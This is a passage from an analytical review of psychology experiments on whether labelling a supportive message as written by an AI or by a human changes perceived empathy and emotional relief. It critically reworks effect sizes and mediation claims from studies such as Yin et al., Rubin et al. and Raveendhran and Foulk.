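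Li and Shih's exclusions could have had this effect, but probably not enough to explain their whole result. If their groups were about equal in size, the 87 doubters were roughly one in eight of those who saw the human label. For their exclusion to create the entire 0.3-point advantage, the doubters would have had to do more than two points worse than the people who stayed in the analysis. Anger among the people who stayed fell by about 1.4 points on average, so the average doubter would have had to finish the conversation about a point angrier than before. A few people might react that way to a fake expert, but it seems unlikely that the average doubter did.

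Researchers could deal with much of this uncertainty by publishing the comparison both with and without the participants who doubted they were talking to a human. If the human label helps, the result for everyone will tend to be too low because some people didn't believe it, while the result for believers may be too high because it leaves out the most dissatisfied people.

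## What does an AI label do to a single supportive message?

An AI label usually makes people rate a supportive message as less empathic, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, but it seldom makes them dislike it. Readers who don't know who wrote the messages tend to prefer the AI-written ones, so a truthfully labelled AI message often does about as well as a human one, or slightly better.

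In experiments with a single written reply, researchers can reveal the supposed author only when the reply arrives, so the label does not change the conversation itself.

### Changing the author and the label separately

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) used a two-by-two design in *AI can help people feel heard*. They asked people online to record themselves describing a complicated situation they were dealing with. Other participants replied to some of the recordings, trying to make the speaker feel understood. Microsoft's Bing Chat replied to the rest, at a similar length. The speakers later came back to read their reply, and the researchers only then told them, truthfully or not, whether a person or Bing Chat had written it.

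Recipients rated how "heard" the reply made them feel, using six items such as "This response makes me feel understood". *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistical analysis, reruns the study's analysis on data from 455 people. The row and column averages in the table below come from that page. The four averages inside the table are estimates based on those averages and the page's standardised differences between groups, so they could be off by about a tenth of a point.

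| Feeling heard (1–7) | Told "human" | Told "AI" | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human wrote it | 5.5 | 4.8 | 5.17 |
| Bing Chat wrote it | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.74 |
| Column average | 5.81 | 5.13 | |

The best combination was a Bing Chat reply that the recipient thought a person had written. The worst was a person's reply with an AI label. Having Bing Chat write the reply added 0.57 points (d of about 0.41), while the AI label took away 0.68 (d = 0.49). The label lowered scores by about the same amount whoever had written the reply, so the two effects can simply be added. For truthfully labelled replies, they nearly cancel:

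0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11

Bing Chat scored 5.4 and people scored 5.5, a small gap of 0.08 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 in favour of people to 0.20 in favour of Bing Chat, so either could have a small real advantage.

Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, take the near-tie as a sign that people can benefit from an AI's empathy even when they know its source. That seems fair, but the human replies came from untrained strangers, so the near-tie doesn't show that an AI would match a friend or a counsellor.

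The result also depends on what researchers ask. The AI label lowered recipients' sense of connection to the responder by 0.93 points, but their ratings of the reply's accuracy by only 0.32. When the labels were truthful, Bing Chat did slightly better on accuracy (d = 0.26) and people did slightly better on connection (d = 0.17), although neither difference was statistically significant. Recipients can judge accuracy by checking the reply against what they said, whoever wrote it, but their sense of connection depends much more on who they think wrote it.

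In a follow-up study, outside raters judged that Bing Chat gave more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than the human writers. The Manchester researchers, however, found that specific, usable steps helped explain why language models did better than people. But Yin and colleagues measured whether people felt heard, and advice may make someone feel better without making them feel heard.

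People who liked AI reacted less negatively to the label, according to USC Marshall School of Business' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard*. In it, Wakslak suggests that the penalty might shrink if attitudes to AI improve. That is plausible, but comparing different people at one time doesn't show how a person's reaction will change when their attitude does.

### Nine studies with only AI replies

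*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants in which AI wrote every reply and only the label changed. When people believed a human had written a reply, they rated it as more empathic and supportive, and they reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. The pattern held across different reply lengths, delays and language models.

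Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, describes the first study, which had 725 participants. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. Participants then described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. GPT-4 wrote the replies in both groups. The human label raised ratings of empathy by d = 0.34 and ratings of "positivity resonance", a measure of shared warmth, energy and trust, by d = 0.43.

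Zhao repeated the study using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and analyzed data from 272 participants. The effects were similar, with d = 0.47 for empathy and 0.37 for positivity resonance. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or a quirk of GPT-4.

Participants in Rubin and colleagues' study were told whether their partner was human or AI before they wrote, so the label might have affected their messages and therefore the replies. Yin and colleagues' design rules this out, and they found a label effect of about the same size, so changes in the messages probably don't explain much of Rubin and colleagues' result.

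People who thought they had an AI partner still responded fairly warmly, so Scimex's headline, *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, exaggerates the findings. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of the paper with five studies and 3,471 participants, reports that people rated all the replies positively. In Zhao's replication, positivity resonance averaged 70 out of 100 with the AI label and 78 with the human label.

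The label's effect also depends on what kind of empathy a reply expresses. Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that emphasised understanding the person's emotions (cognitive empathy), sharing them (affective empathy) or caring about the person's well-being (motivational empathy). The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that the human label raised ratings of replies that emphasised sharing or caring, but barely changed ratings of those that emphasised understanding.

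For a chatbot that says it is an AI, this suggests that "You were counting on that promotion, and they gave it to someone with less experience" is a safer reply than "My heart aches for you." The first reply shows that the chatbot has taken in the facts, while the second depends on the user believing that the chatbot has feelings.

The researchers also offered people a choice between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. Many chose to wait for the human, and some were willing to wait up to two years. Some would wait just for a person to read about their experience without replying. Those who chose a human expected more understanding, shared feeling and care, while those who chose the AI mostly wanted speed or were curious. Most upsetting events hurt less after two years, so people who accept such a wait probably want something other than quick relief. Their choice is therefore weak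 evidence of which reply would improve their mood today.

### When people suspect AI help

A human label doesn't help as much if the recipient suspects that the person used AI. Rubin and colleagues asked participants how much they thought AI had helped with the replies labeled as human. The more AI help people suspected, the less empathy and support they perceived.

This is a correlation, and suspicion may not have caused the low ratings. The researchers hadn't told anyone to suspect AI, so people may have become suspicious because a reply seemed generic, and they would have rated such a reply poorly whether or not they thought AI wrote it. Zhao found a pattern in the same direction, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from chance.

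*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) avoided this problem by assigning readers a belief about the source of the advice. In the first study, 1,050 people read medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered empathy ratings by d = 0.27, and the joint label lowered them almost as much (d = 0.26). The label had no effect on how easy readers found the advice to understand.

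Medical advice has a different purpose from comfort, so the same penalty may not apply to a friend's message. But the result makes it more likely that believing AI was involved lowers ratings, and that people don't suspect AI only because a message is badly written. If so, someone who asks a chatbot to polish a kind message they wrote could lose more by mentioning the chatbot than they gained from the polishing.

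### Does the label affect every kind of empathy?

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports weaker label effects in two preregistered experiments. Participants read advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. The researchers chose the 50 human texts and 50 GPT-4 texts that earlier readers had judged most likely to be human-written. Each participant rated five texts on a 1-to-5 scale for overall quality and for each kind of empathy.

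Among the 641 people analyzed in the first experiment, the label had no statistically significant effect on any rating. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for quality (d = 0.41), understanding (d = 0.50) and care (d = 0.34), but not for shared feeling. When both were labeled truthfully, GPT-4's advice averaged 3.91 for quality and human advice 3.64.

The instructions in this experiment may have been too easy to miss. The researchers excluded 288 of the original 931 participants because they couldn't correctly recall who they had been told wrote the texts. For the second experiment, with 500 people in the analysis, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon of a person or a robot.

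This time the AI label did lower ratings of overall quality, from 3.91 to 3.60, and of shared feeling, from 3.41 to 3.08. It did not significantly affect ratings of understanding or care. GPT-4's texts still scored higher than human ones for understanding (d = 0.68) and care. The paper also gives d = 0.68 for care, but this seems to be a mistake, because the averages of 4.28 and 3.93 imply a d of about 0.38.

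Festor and colleagues conclude that perceived empathy depends mainly on the language of a message and that evidence of bias against AI is limited. Their results show that the text mattered more than the label in this setting, but not that the label is harmless. In the first experiment, all four average ratings were lower with the AI label than with the human label, whether a human or GPT-4 had written the advice. In the second, the p-values were 0.012 for care and 0.04 for understanding, both above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01.

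The evidence for a label effect was therefore strongest for shared feeling, weaker for care and weakest for understanding. This broadly fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the label matters less for understanding. Zhao similarly found a clear penalty for shared feeling and care but an uncertain one for understanding.

AI-labelled texts' lower ratings for shared feeling may partly reflect a reasonable answer to the question. Festor and colleagues asked whether the author seemed "to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". Someone who believes an AI wrote the advice has good reason to disagree, even if they find the advice kind and useful. Surprisingly, people who read AI-labelled texts still gave an average rating near the middle of the scale.

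The researchers acknowledge that participants were also judging advice meant for somebody else. A reader who isn't upset may judge the advice as a piece of writing, while someone who has just described their own breakup may care more about whether a person read what they wrote.

### A test with clinical psychology students

An experiment with 84 graduate students in clinical psychology suggests that the label also influences how people training to be therapists judge a therapist's words. Dolan (2026), in *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, describes how Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain showed the students three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customised ChatGPT 4. The students, who had all completed three to six months of clinical internship, rated the excerpts for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness.

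| What the students knew | Higher ratings |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | AI excerpts |
| The labels, which were swapped | AI excerpts, labelled "human" |
| The true sources | Human excerpts |

The result with swapped labels may not reflect an effect of the labels, because the students had already preferred the AI excerpts without any. Their preference reversed only in the last result, when they knew the true sources and preferred the human excerpts.

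With truthful labels, the students preferred the human excerpts, a stronger effect than the near-tie Yin and colleagues found. But the students rated the excerpts in three phases, and by the last one they knew the researchers had misled them. They may have guessed the study's purpose or felt annoyed at being fooled. As future therapists, they also had a professional reason to prefer the human excerpts. With only three excerpts of each kind, one unusually good or bad excerpt could have greatly affected the result.

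### How large are the two effects?

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and describes two opposing effects. People rate AI's language as more empathic than human language, but rate a message as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* calls these the "AI advantage" and the "AI penalty".

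The review draws on *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses*, a short statistical summary of both effects. Gueorguieva and colleagues give its combined estimate of the AI advantage as g = 0.54, based on 19 effect sizes that all favoured AI. The d = 0.55 sometimes reported probably comes from this estimate, since g and d are nearly the same.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found a slightly smaller advantage in their own data. Raters scored replies from three language models between 0.37 and 0.45 standard deviations higher for empathy than replies by paid writers with a background in psychology. In other studies in the review, people still rated AI higher when it was compared with trained crisis responders. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from comparing AI with careless amateurs, though none of these writers knew the person they were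 writing to.

The AI penalty varies more from study to study.

| Study | Who gave the ratings | What they rated | AI penalty (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | People who had described their own situation | Feeling heard | 0.49 |
| Zhao | People who had described their own experience | Empathy | 0.47 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | People who had described their own experience | Empathy | 0.34 |
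| Reis and colleagues, first study | Readers of medical advice | Empathy | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Readers of advice to someone else | Overall quality | 0.26 |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Readers of advice to someone else | Shared feeling | 0.21 |

The penalty was larger when people had confided something themselves. That makes sense, but the evidence comes from only a few studies, which also differ in their questions and the kind of text people read.

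If the pattern is real, the combined estimate of the AI advantage may mislead people designing support services. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, the 23 studies that Ong and colleagues reviewed most commonly had independent raters judge replies to written scenarios. Subtracting outside readers' penalty for an AI label, about 0.25, from the combined advantage of 0.54 would leave a labelled AI message well ahead. But when Yin and colleagues measured both effects among people who had confided a problem, the penalty (0.49) was larger than the advantage (0.41). These figures are more relevant to somebody using a chatbot for support, although they come from a single experiment with an early model.

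Newer models may write better messages, which would increase their advantage over human writers without necessarily changing the penalty from an AI label. In Li, Herderich and colleagues' study of reappraisal, people rated GPT-4's messages above human ones even when they knew AI had written them.

### What these studies measure about emotion

Most of these results are message ratings. Festor and colleagues' participants and the clinical psychology students both judged a text, so neither study shows whether a label changes how much a message helps. Yin and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues came closer to measuring this by asking recipients about their own feelings.

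USC Marshall reports that people who received Bing Chat's replies felt more hope and less distress than those who received human replies. But people who learned that an AI had written their reply also felt uneasy, which the school compares to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel when something artificial seems almost human. Yin and colleagues asked participants about the emotions they felt in their situation before the reply, but used different questions afterward, so we can compare groups but it is hard to say how much any person's mood changed.

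Scimex lists the positive feelings in Rubin and colleagues' research as comfort, validation, happiness and being understood, and the negative ones as feeling disturbed, angry, distressed or annoyed. Some of these are close to ratings of the message itself. Saying that a reply made you feel understood, for example, is much like saying that the reply was understanding.

Negative feelings pose a different problem, because they could be about the original event or about the reply. Suppose the mother on the late shift gets a thoughtful message and learns that a machine wrote it. She might be annoyed by that but feel less ashamed about missing the play. If researchers asked only about annoyance, they would miss the change in shame and underestimate how much the message helped. In Keung and So's experiment, people's opinion of their counsellor fell when they learned it was an AI, but their stress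 hardly changed.

This might also help explain why Rubin and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Raveendhran and Foulk, whose participants reported less stress and anxiety after a single message if they believed it came from an AI. Rubin and colleagues asked about several feelings that a reply can easily provoke by itself, while Raveendhran and Foulk asked more directly about distress. But Rubin and colleagues' participants also described real experiences, while Raveendhran and Foulk's imagined one.

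Neither Yin and colleagues nor Rubin and colleagues included a group that got no reply, so it is unknown how much relief a reply gave under either label. The emotions they measured also mix valence (how pleasant a feeling is) with arousal (how activated a person feels), so a label that only calmed people could look like it improved their mood.

According to APS Observer, many of the studies in this field are short and don't examine factors such as culture or loneliness. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) point out in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* that researchers also usually assign people to a human or an AI. Outside a study, people can choose. Someone who opens a chatbot already knows what it is, and may react differently from a volunteer who has just learned that their supportive partner was an AI.

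## Why would a belief about the partner change how support feels?

Experiments disagree about whether the human or the AI label helps more, and researchers have proposed several explanations, which make different predictions.

| Explanation | Label that should help | Where the label should matter most |
|---|---|---|
| A supporter has to be able to feel and care | Human | Messages that express shared feeling or care |
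| Empathy signals that someone will care in future | Human | People the recipient may need again |
| Machines don't judge | AI | Embarrassing problems |
| People expect little empathy from machines | AI | Good replies, read by people new to chatbots |
| People treat computers as social partners out of habit | Neither | Nowhere, if the chatbot behaves enough like a person |

### Why support might feel better from a human

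Comfort may depend on believing that the supporter has feelings. Nautilus quotes Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, as saying that a chatbot that claims to share someone's pain is "just faking it". Perry thinks a chatbot can take another person's perspective but can't share their joy or pain, because sharing feelings comes from real-life experience. Perry (2026) adds in *The Artificial-Empathy Paradox* that people may value human empathy because humans can actually care.

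This fits Rubin and colleagues' finding that the human label mattered mostly for messages about sharing or caring, not understanding. The Justice's *Psychology department colloquium* (2026) gives "I'm here for you" as one of the caring messages. Someone can say that without claiming to share a feeling, so the chatbot's lack of feelings can't fully explain the effect unless people also think that caring requires feelings.

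The preprint *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI* challenges definitions of empathy that depend on the helper's own emotional experience. It notes that people often report feeling cared for by AI, and proposes a different definition. The dispute is partly about what "empathy" means. If empathy requires a helper with feelings, AI can't provide it, but its messages might still make someone feel better.

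Perry's other argument, made in *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), is that genuine human empathy changes what people expect from a relationship, including how close it will be and how committed the other person will be later. The paper adds that this effect weakens when empathy becomes easy to give, automated or outsourced. In the lecture that The Justice reported, Perry gave the example of a colleague or neighbour who is unexpectedly kind. The recipient feels better, but also learns that this may be someone to trust. The kindness is informative because people have limited time and energy to spend on others.

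Some invented numbers show why the effort matters. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that a colleague would help you in a crisis. Of colleagues who would help, 80% would also write you a thoughtful message after a bad week. Of those who wouldn't, only 20% would write one, because it takes half an hour. If you get a message, the chance that its writer would help rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

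Now suppose a chatbot can write the message in seconds, so 70% of the unhelpful colleagues send one too. The chance is then only 0.33, and you learn almost nothing about your colleague from the message, even if it is as well written as before. This could explain why people value a human message less when they suspect that AI helped with it.

*The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026) reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support, as the signal argument implies, but people who like a message may also assume that its writer worked hard on it. The argument is also more about what a message is worth to a relationship than about how much it immediately relieves distress.

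### Why it might feel better from a machine

Raveendhran and Foulk also start from people's belief that AI has no feelings, but make the opposite prediction. They draw on mind perception theory, which distinguishes agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) from experience (the capacity to feel). People see AI as having much less experience than humans, and so as having no social motive to disapprove of anyone. People who confide in AI should therefore worry less that it will think badly of them (fear of negative evaluation).

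Beattie and High (2022), in *I Get by With a Little Help From My Bots*, suggest that a chatbot may resemble a "weak tie", such as an acquaintance or stranger, in whom people confide because that person judges less than a close friend and doesn't expect support in return. They also suggest that a dismissive message might hurt less from a machine, because people can blame it on technical limits but expect a human to know better.

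Low expectations might also make AI support seem more effective, as Raveendhran and Foulk predict. If people expect hardly any empathy from an AI, an ordinary kind reply may exceed their expectations, while the same reply from a human would only meet them.

Both sides agree that people think AI lacks feelings but disagree about what follows from that belief, so showing that people hold it can't settle which label is better.

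### Why it might make no difference

People may react to social behaviour before they think about where it comes from. Lee and Hahn (2024), in *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots*, describe a research tradition called "computers are social actors". In one classic finding, people rated a computer's performance more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on paper or on another computer, apparently out of politeness, though they knew it was a machine. If people respond to comfort in the same automatic way, a chatbot with enough human-like cues should comfort them about as well as a person would, whatever they are told it is.

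### Raveendhran and Foulk's experiments

Raveendhran and Foulk ran a pilot study with 199 people and six experiments with 3,341, all employed American adults recruited online. In the pilot, participants rated what they generally expect of humans and AI on scales from 1 to 7. They expected humans to be much more capable than AI of judging people negatively (6.20 compared with 3.76) and of empathy (6.41 compared with 2.69). The score of 3.76 is close to the middle of the scale, so people didn't rule out being judged by an AI.

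Four of the experiments kept the replies or the chatbot the same and varied only what participants believed about their partner. The other two compared real human partners with a real AI, so both the replies and the belief differed.

| Experiment | People | What differed | Results (effect sizes are d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | Label on one recorded message | With the AI label, less fear of judgement (0.44) and less distress (0.28 to 0.57) |
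| 2 | 1,099 | Label on one recorded message | With the AI label, less fear of judgement (0.34) and less distress (0.23 to 0.30) |
| 4 | 499 | Label on a GPT-4o chatbot | With the AI label, empathy exceeded expectations more (0.28) |
| 5 | 294 | Label on a GPT-4o chatbot | With the AI label, empathy exceeded expectations more (0.35) and support seemed more effective (0.33) |
| 3 | 448 | A real person or GPT-3.5 Turbo | With the AI, less fear of judgement (0.43), but no significant difference in distress |
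| 6 | 401 | A real person or GPT-4o | No significant difference in how effective the support seemed |

The figures for the second experiment compare the AI group with the coworker and hotline groups combined.

When only the label changed, participants who believed the support came from an AI reported less distress or thought the support more effective. Neither advantage appeared with real partners. The abstract lists the third experiment among those in which less fear of judgement improved well-being, but according to a footnote, the two groups did not differ significantly on stress, anxiety or negative affect.

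Raveendhran and Foulk had not predicted a difference there, because each participant got a different reply and the quality varied. That is reasonable, but the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.27, about the size of the label's effect on stress in the second experiment. The p-values ranged from 0.45 to 0.73, so none of the results was close to significant. The benefit may be smaller when people describe something that really happened to them, or the human helpers may have written better messages than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

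### Did less fear of judgement cause the relief?

Raveendhran and Foulk used mediation analysis to argue that it did. The method splits the effect of a label into a part that goes through fear of judgement and a part that doesn't. The first part, called the indirect effect, is a product:

indirect effect = a × b

Here a is how much the AI label changes fear, and b is how much distress rises with each extra point of fear among people who saw the same label. In the first experiment, the AI label lowered fear by 0.45 points on a five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect on stress ran from −0.30 to −0.13, with a midpoint of about −0.21. The total effect on stress was −0.42, so fear accounts for roughly half of it. For anxiety, which showed the largest effect, the same calculation gives only about 30%, so even if the method works perfectly, most of that effect must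 have come through something else.

A bigger problem is that the study randomly assigned the label but not the level of fear. The label's effect on fear (a) can therefore be interpreted as causal, but the link between fear and distress (b) is only a correlation. Participants rated both after the same message, and someone still tense from the supervisor's rudeness might worry more about everyone's opinion. If so, the label could have reduced tension first, which then reduced fear of judgement. The measures also overlap, since the negative-affect scale includes "anxious", "frightened" and "intimidated".

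In the first experiment, people who thought an AI had comforted them still reported surprisingly high fear that it would judge them, averaging 3.00 out of 5. Some of that fear was probably left over from the supervisor. In the third experiment, where people described real incidents, fear averaged only 1.39 with the AI and 1.74 with a person, so there was little fear of judgement for an AI to relieve.

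The third experiment also produced an indirect effect without a significant overall effect. For stress, the midpoint of the interval for the indirect effect is about −0.11. If the true overall effect was close to zero, then either something else about the AI raised stress by about 0.11, or the indirect effect is only a correlation. Worse messages or the feeling that nobody cared could have raised stress. The data don't show which of these explanations is correct.

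A more direct test would change fear without changing the partner, for example by promising some participants that a human helper will never learn who they are. The second experiment did something similar by comparing a coworker with a stranger from a hotline, but fear was nearly the same in both groups (3.21 and 3.12), so the comparison can't show how reducing fear affects distress.

Confiding more doesn't seem to explain why people felt better. In the fifth experiment, those with the AI label said they could express negative emotions more freely (3.43 compared with 2.91). But people's use of emotional words, as counted by software, did not differ significantly between the labels.

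### An interviewer that might have an audience

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that belief itself changes fear of judgement. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had people talk about their health and mood to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Software ran the interviewer for some participants, while a hidden person chose its questions and reactions for others. Independently of this, the researchers told participants either that the interviewer was automated or that a colleague in another room was controlling it.

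People who thought the interviewer was automated tried less to make a good impression and had lower fear scores, averaging 16.54 compared with 18.61 for those who thought a person controlled it. Whether a person actually controlled it made no significant difference to either result, even though the automated version made more mistakes.

The paper gives the effect on fear as d = 0.75, but its test statistic, F(1, 130) = 4.90, implies about half that (2 × √(4.90/130) = 0.39). The smaller figure is close to the effects that Raveendhran and Foulk found. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people and kept 154. Most of those excluded had failed a question about who controlled the interviewer, so the result may not hold for people who are harder to convince.

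The experiment also tests the effect of being watched, because the researchers told the "human" group that the colleague could see and hear them. One participant said they "would have said a lot more stuff" otherwise. A hidden observer is more unsettling than a friend or counsellor who openly offers help. The interviewer was screening people for symptoms, not trying to relieve distress, and Gratch and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt better.

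### Do low expectations help?

In Raveendhran and Foulk's fourth experiment, participants again expected much less empathy from AI than from humans. They then talked to the same chatbot, labeled as either an AI or a human, and rated its empathy from 0 (less than expected) to 100 (more than expected). The average rating was 71.92 with the AI label and 65.49 with the human label.

An AI can exceed expectations by more than a human does and still seem less empathic. If people expect an AI to score 2 out of 7 for empathy and then rate it 4, it exceeds expectations by two points. A human who is expected to score 6 and is rated 6 only meets expectations, but still seems more empathic than the AI. The result is therefore compatible with the many experiments in which people rated AI-labelled messages as less empathic.

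The fifth experiment repeated the comparison and found averages of 59.27 and 50.13. The label changed the score by six to nine points. Scores differed more between the two experiments, by 13 to 15 points, even though both used the same model and question, so something besides the label must also affect them.

Participants in the fifth experiment also rated the AI support as more effective (3.00 compared with 2.59). But they were rating whether they could "really count on this form of support" to feel better after negative encounters. People can open a chatbot whenever they like, and may never reach the same hotline worker again. They could have rated the AI higher for that reason, without having felt any better after the conversation.

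Suspicion could produce the same result. The researchers told the "human" group that they were chatting with a trained hotline worker, but GPT-4o wrote every reply. Anyone who suspected this had a good reason to think less of the hotline. The researchers didn't check whether participants believed they were chatting with a person, because they worried that asking would influence the answers.

Experiments that changed expectations directly provide little evidence that low expectations make support feel better. *Support seeker expectations* describes a fictional computer program called ListenerBot, which looked like an old computer terminal, with green text on a black screen. In the study, 234 students each described a problem of their own to it. Before the conversation, some students read that 95% of earlier trials had gone badly, some read that they had gone well, and others read nothing about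 them. ListenerBot then gave either highly person-centred replies, which acknowledged the student's feelings and offered a reappraisal, or replies that denied and criticised those feelings.

*Support seeker expectations, support message quality, and supportive interaction processes and outcomes* reports that students who expected help wrote more and rated ListenerBot more favourably than those who expected none. If low expectations were an advantage, the students who expected no help should have given the higher ratings. Distress fell more after the person-centred replies. Expectations affected distress only indirectly, through students' opinion of ListenerBot. The analysis of this indirect effect has the same weakness as Raveendhran and Foulk's.

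Rheu, Dai and colleagues varied expectations in *When a Chatbot Disappoints You* by introducing a chatbot as an expert or a non-expert. People rated it well under either label when it responded to what they had said. When it gave generic replies, people who had been told it was an expert rated it lower and felt less validated than those told it was a non-expert. However, both experiments compared descriptions of a machine, and expectations about humans and machines might work differently.

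### Does comfort require a mind?

Lee and Hahn compared emotional support with practical information, which shouldn't require a helper with feelings. They analysed data from 137 Koreans who described a stressful event in a relationship to Allen, a scripted chatbot on Facebook Messenger. Allen asked everyone questions, and also gave one group relationship advice and another group understanding and encouragement.

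The researchers measured explicit mind perception by asking participants whether Allen could think for itself or feel pain and fear. They used a cartoon about a white lie, in which Allen receives a gift it didn't want, to measure implicit mind perception, which means treating something as if it had a mind without deliberately deciding that it does.

People who explicitly saw a mind in the chatbot Allen found its messages more effective. Among people who did not implicitly see a mind in it, emotional support made the messages less effective, but advice did not. This fits the idea that people reject comfort from something they think can't feel but still accept information from it.

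But Lee and Hahn measured mind perception after the conversation rather than assigning it, so participants may have seen more of a mind in Allen because they enjoyed the conversation. The groups of 42 to 48 people were also small for detecting how one effect depends on another, and the outcome was a message rating, not a change in mood.

Only one of these studies measured valence and arousal separately, and it involved no supporter. Grecucci, Giorgetta and colleagues (2013), in *Living Emotions, Avoiding Emotions*, used a game in which one player divides ten euros and the other has to accept the result. In their second experiment, 24 people received offers of one to five euros that seemed to come either from a person or at random from a computer. They either reacted naturally or tried to reappraise the offer, then rated their feelings on the nine-point self-assessment manikin. These are the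 averages across the five offers.

| Partner | Valence, natural | Valence, reappraised | Arousal, natural | Arousal, reappraised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 3.98 | 5.27 | 4.68 | 4.95 |
| Human | 4.23 | 5.77 | 5.39 | 5.75 |

Reappraisal raised valence by 1.54 points with a human partner and 1.29 with a computer, a small but statistically significant difference. The paper reports gaps of 1.11 and 2.53 points between the partners, but these seem to be sums over the five offers, and the gaps per rating are about 0.25 and 0.50. Arousal was about 0.7 to 0.8 points higher with a human partner, and reappraisal didn't significantly change that gap.

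The difference in valence may have come from the instructions. Participants playing with a human could tell themselves that the other player didn't have much money to give, while the thoughts suggested for a computer partner were more like "what bad luck". There is more to reinterpret in a person's motives than in a random number. The partner caused the disappointment but didn't suggest the reappraisal, so Grecucci and colleagues' result doesn't show that reappraisal works better when a human suggests it.

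The arousal result may be more relevant to chatbots. If people are more activated whenever they think a human is involved, the effect could be unwelcome for someone who is already anxious and useful for someone who feels flat. It would also fit Raveendhran and Foulk's first experiment, where the AI label reduced anxiety more than it reduced general negative affect. This is speculative, because a player who keeps your money is very different from someone offering comfort.

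### Findings that don't fit

The idea that comfort requires a partner with feelings can't easily explain why the AI label reduced distress in Raveendhran and Foulk's first two experiments. It better explains ratings of shared feeling, which measure fairly directly something people think an AI lacks.

Perry's signal argument doesn't easily explain results with strangers. Most of the experiments that found an advantage for the human label used anonymous partners whom participants would never meet again, so the partners' empathy predicted nothing useful about a future relationship. People may respond to such signals out of habit even when they're useless, but that makes the argument harder to test. Participants in Raveendhran and Foulk's fifth experiment also thought the AI was more likely than the hotline worker to help with other problems in the future (3.34 compared with 2.65). Perry could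 reasonably answer that an AI can be available without being committed.

Fear of judgement can't explain why Li and Shih found that anger fell more when people thought they were talking to a human expert, because a named professional should be more intimidating than a chatbot. Perhaps angry people mostly think somebody else is in the wrong and have little to be ashamed of. If so, the AI label should help more with shame than with anger, but neither project compared the two.

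Low expectations don't explain well why studies often find that people rate a reply as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it, and they don't fit the ListenerBot result either. They could explain why an AI's empathy surprises people, but surprise hasn't reliably led to greater relief.

Habitual social responses may explain why people can feel better after talking to something they know is a machine, and why telling them whether the partner is human or a machine often has only a modest effect. But habit can't explain why Gratch and colleagues' participants became more guarded when they thought a person was controlling the same virtual interviewer, or why players in the bargaining game felt more disgust at a one-euro offer from a human than from a computer (3.54 compared with 2.16).

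Several of these explanations could be right at once. An AI label might make someone less afraid of judgement but also less convinced that anybody cares, and the two effects could cancel out. This could explain the mixed results, but it could explain almost any result unless researchers say in advance which effect should be stronger. For example, the mother who missed her daughter's play might prefer an AI if she is ashamed of herself and a person if she is lonely. An experiment could test this by giving ashamed people and lonely people the same message, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, and comparing which label works better for each group.

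## Does it matter who chose the partner, and what changes with repeated use?

Outside experiments, people usually choose whether to confide in a human or a chatbot, and many return for more conversations. In studies that let people choose, AI works best for those who wanted it. In studies that follow people for weeks, single conversations still bring some relief, but there is little sign that the relief accumulates.

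### People choose humans but rate AI higher

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports four studies in which participants chose whether to receive a supportive reply from a human or an AI. Every reply came from the source they had chosen and was labelled truthfully. In the first three studies, participants imagined a series of situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died, and for each one picked a reply from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". In the fourth, they described six experiences of their own and later received replies to up to two of them.

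| Participants | Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Chose human | AI's lead in empathy (1–7) | AI's lead in feeling heard (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 (one combined score) | — |
| 196 | Imagined | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 195 | Imagined | Selected good writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 148 | Their own | Paid online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

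The preference for humans is consistent but mild. In the second study, 69% of participants chose the human in most of their 20 trials. About 68% would have done so if every participant had a 57.8% chance of choosing the human on each trial, so people seem to have sampled both decks and slightly favored the human one. When the experiences were their own, individuals differed more consistently, and about a quarter chose AI most of the time.

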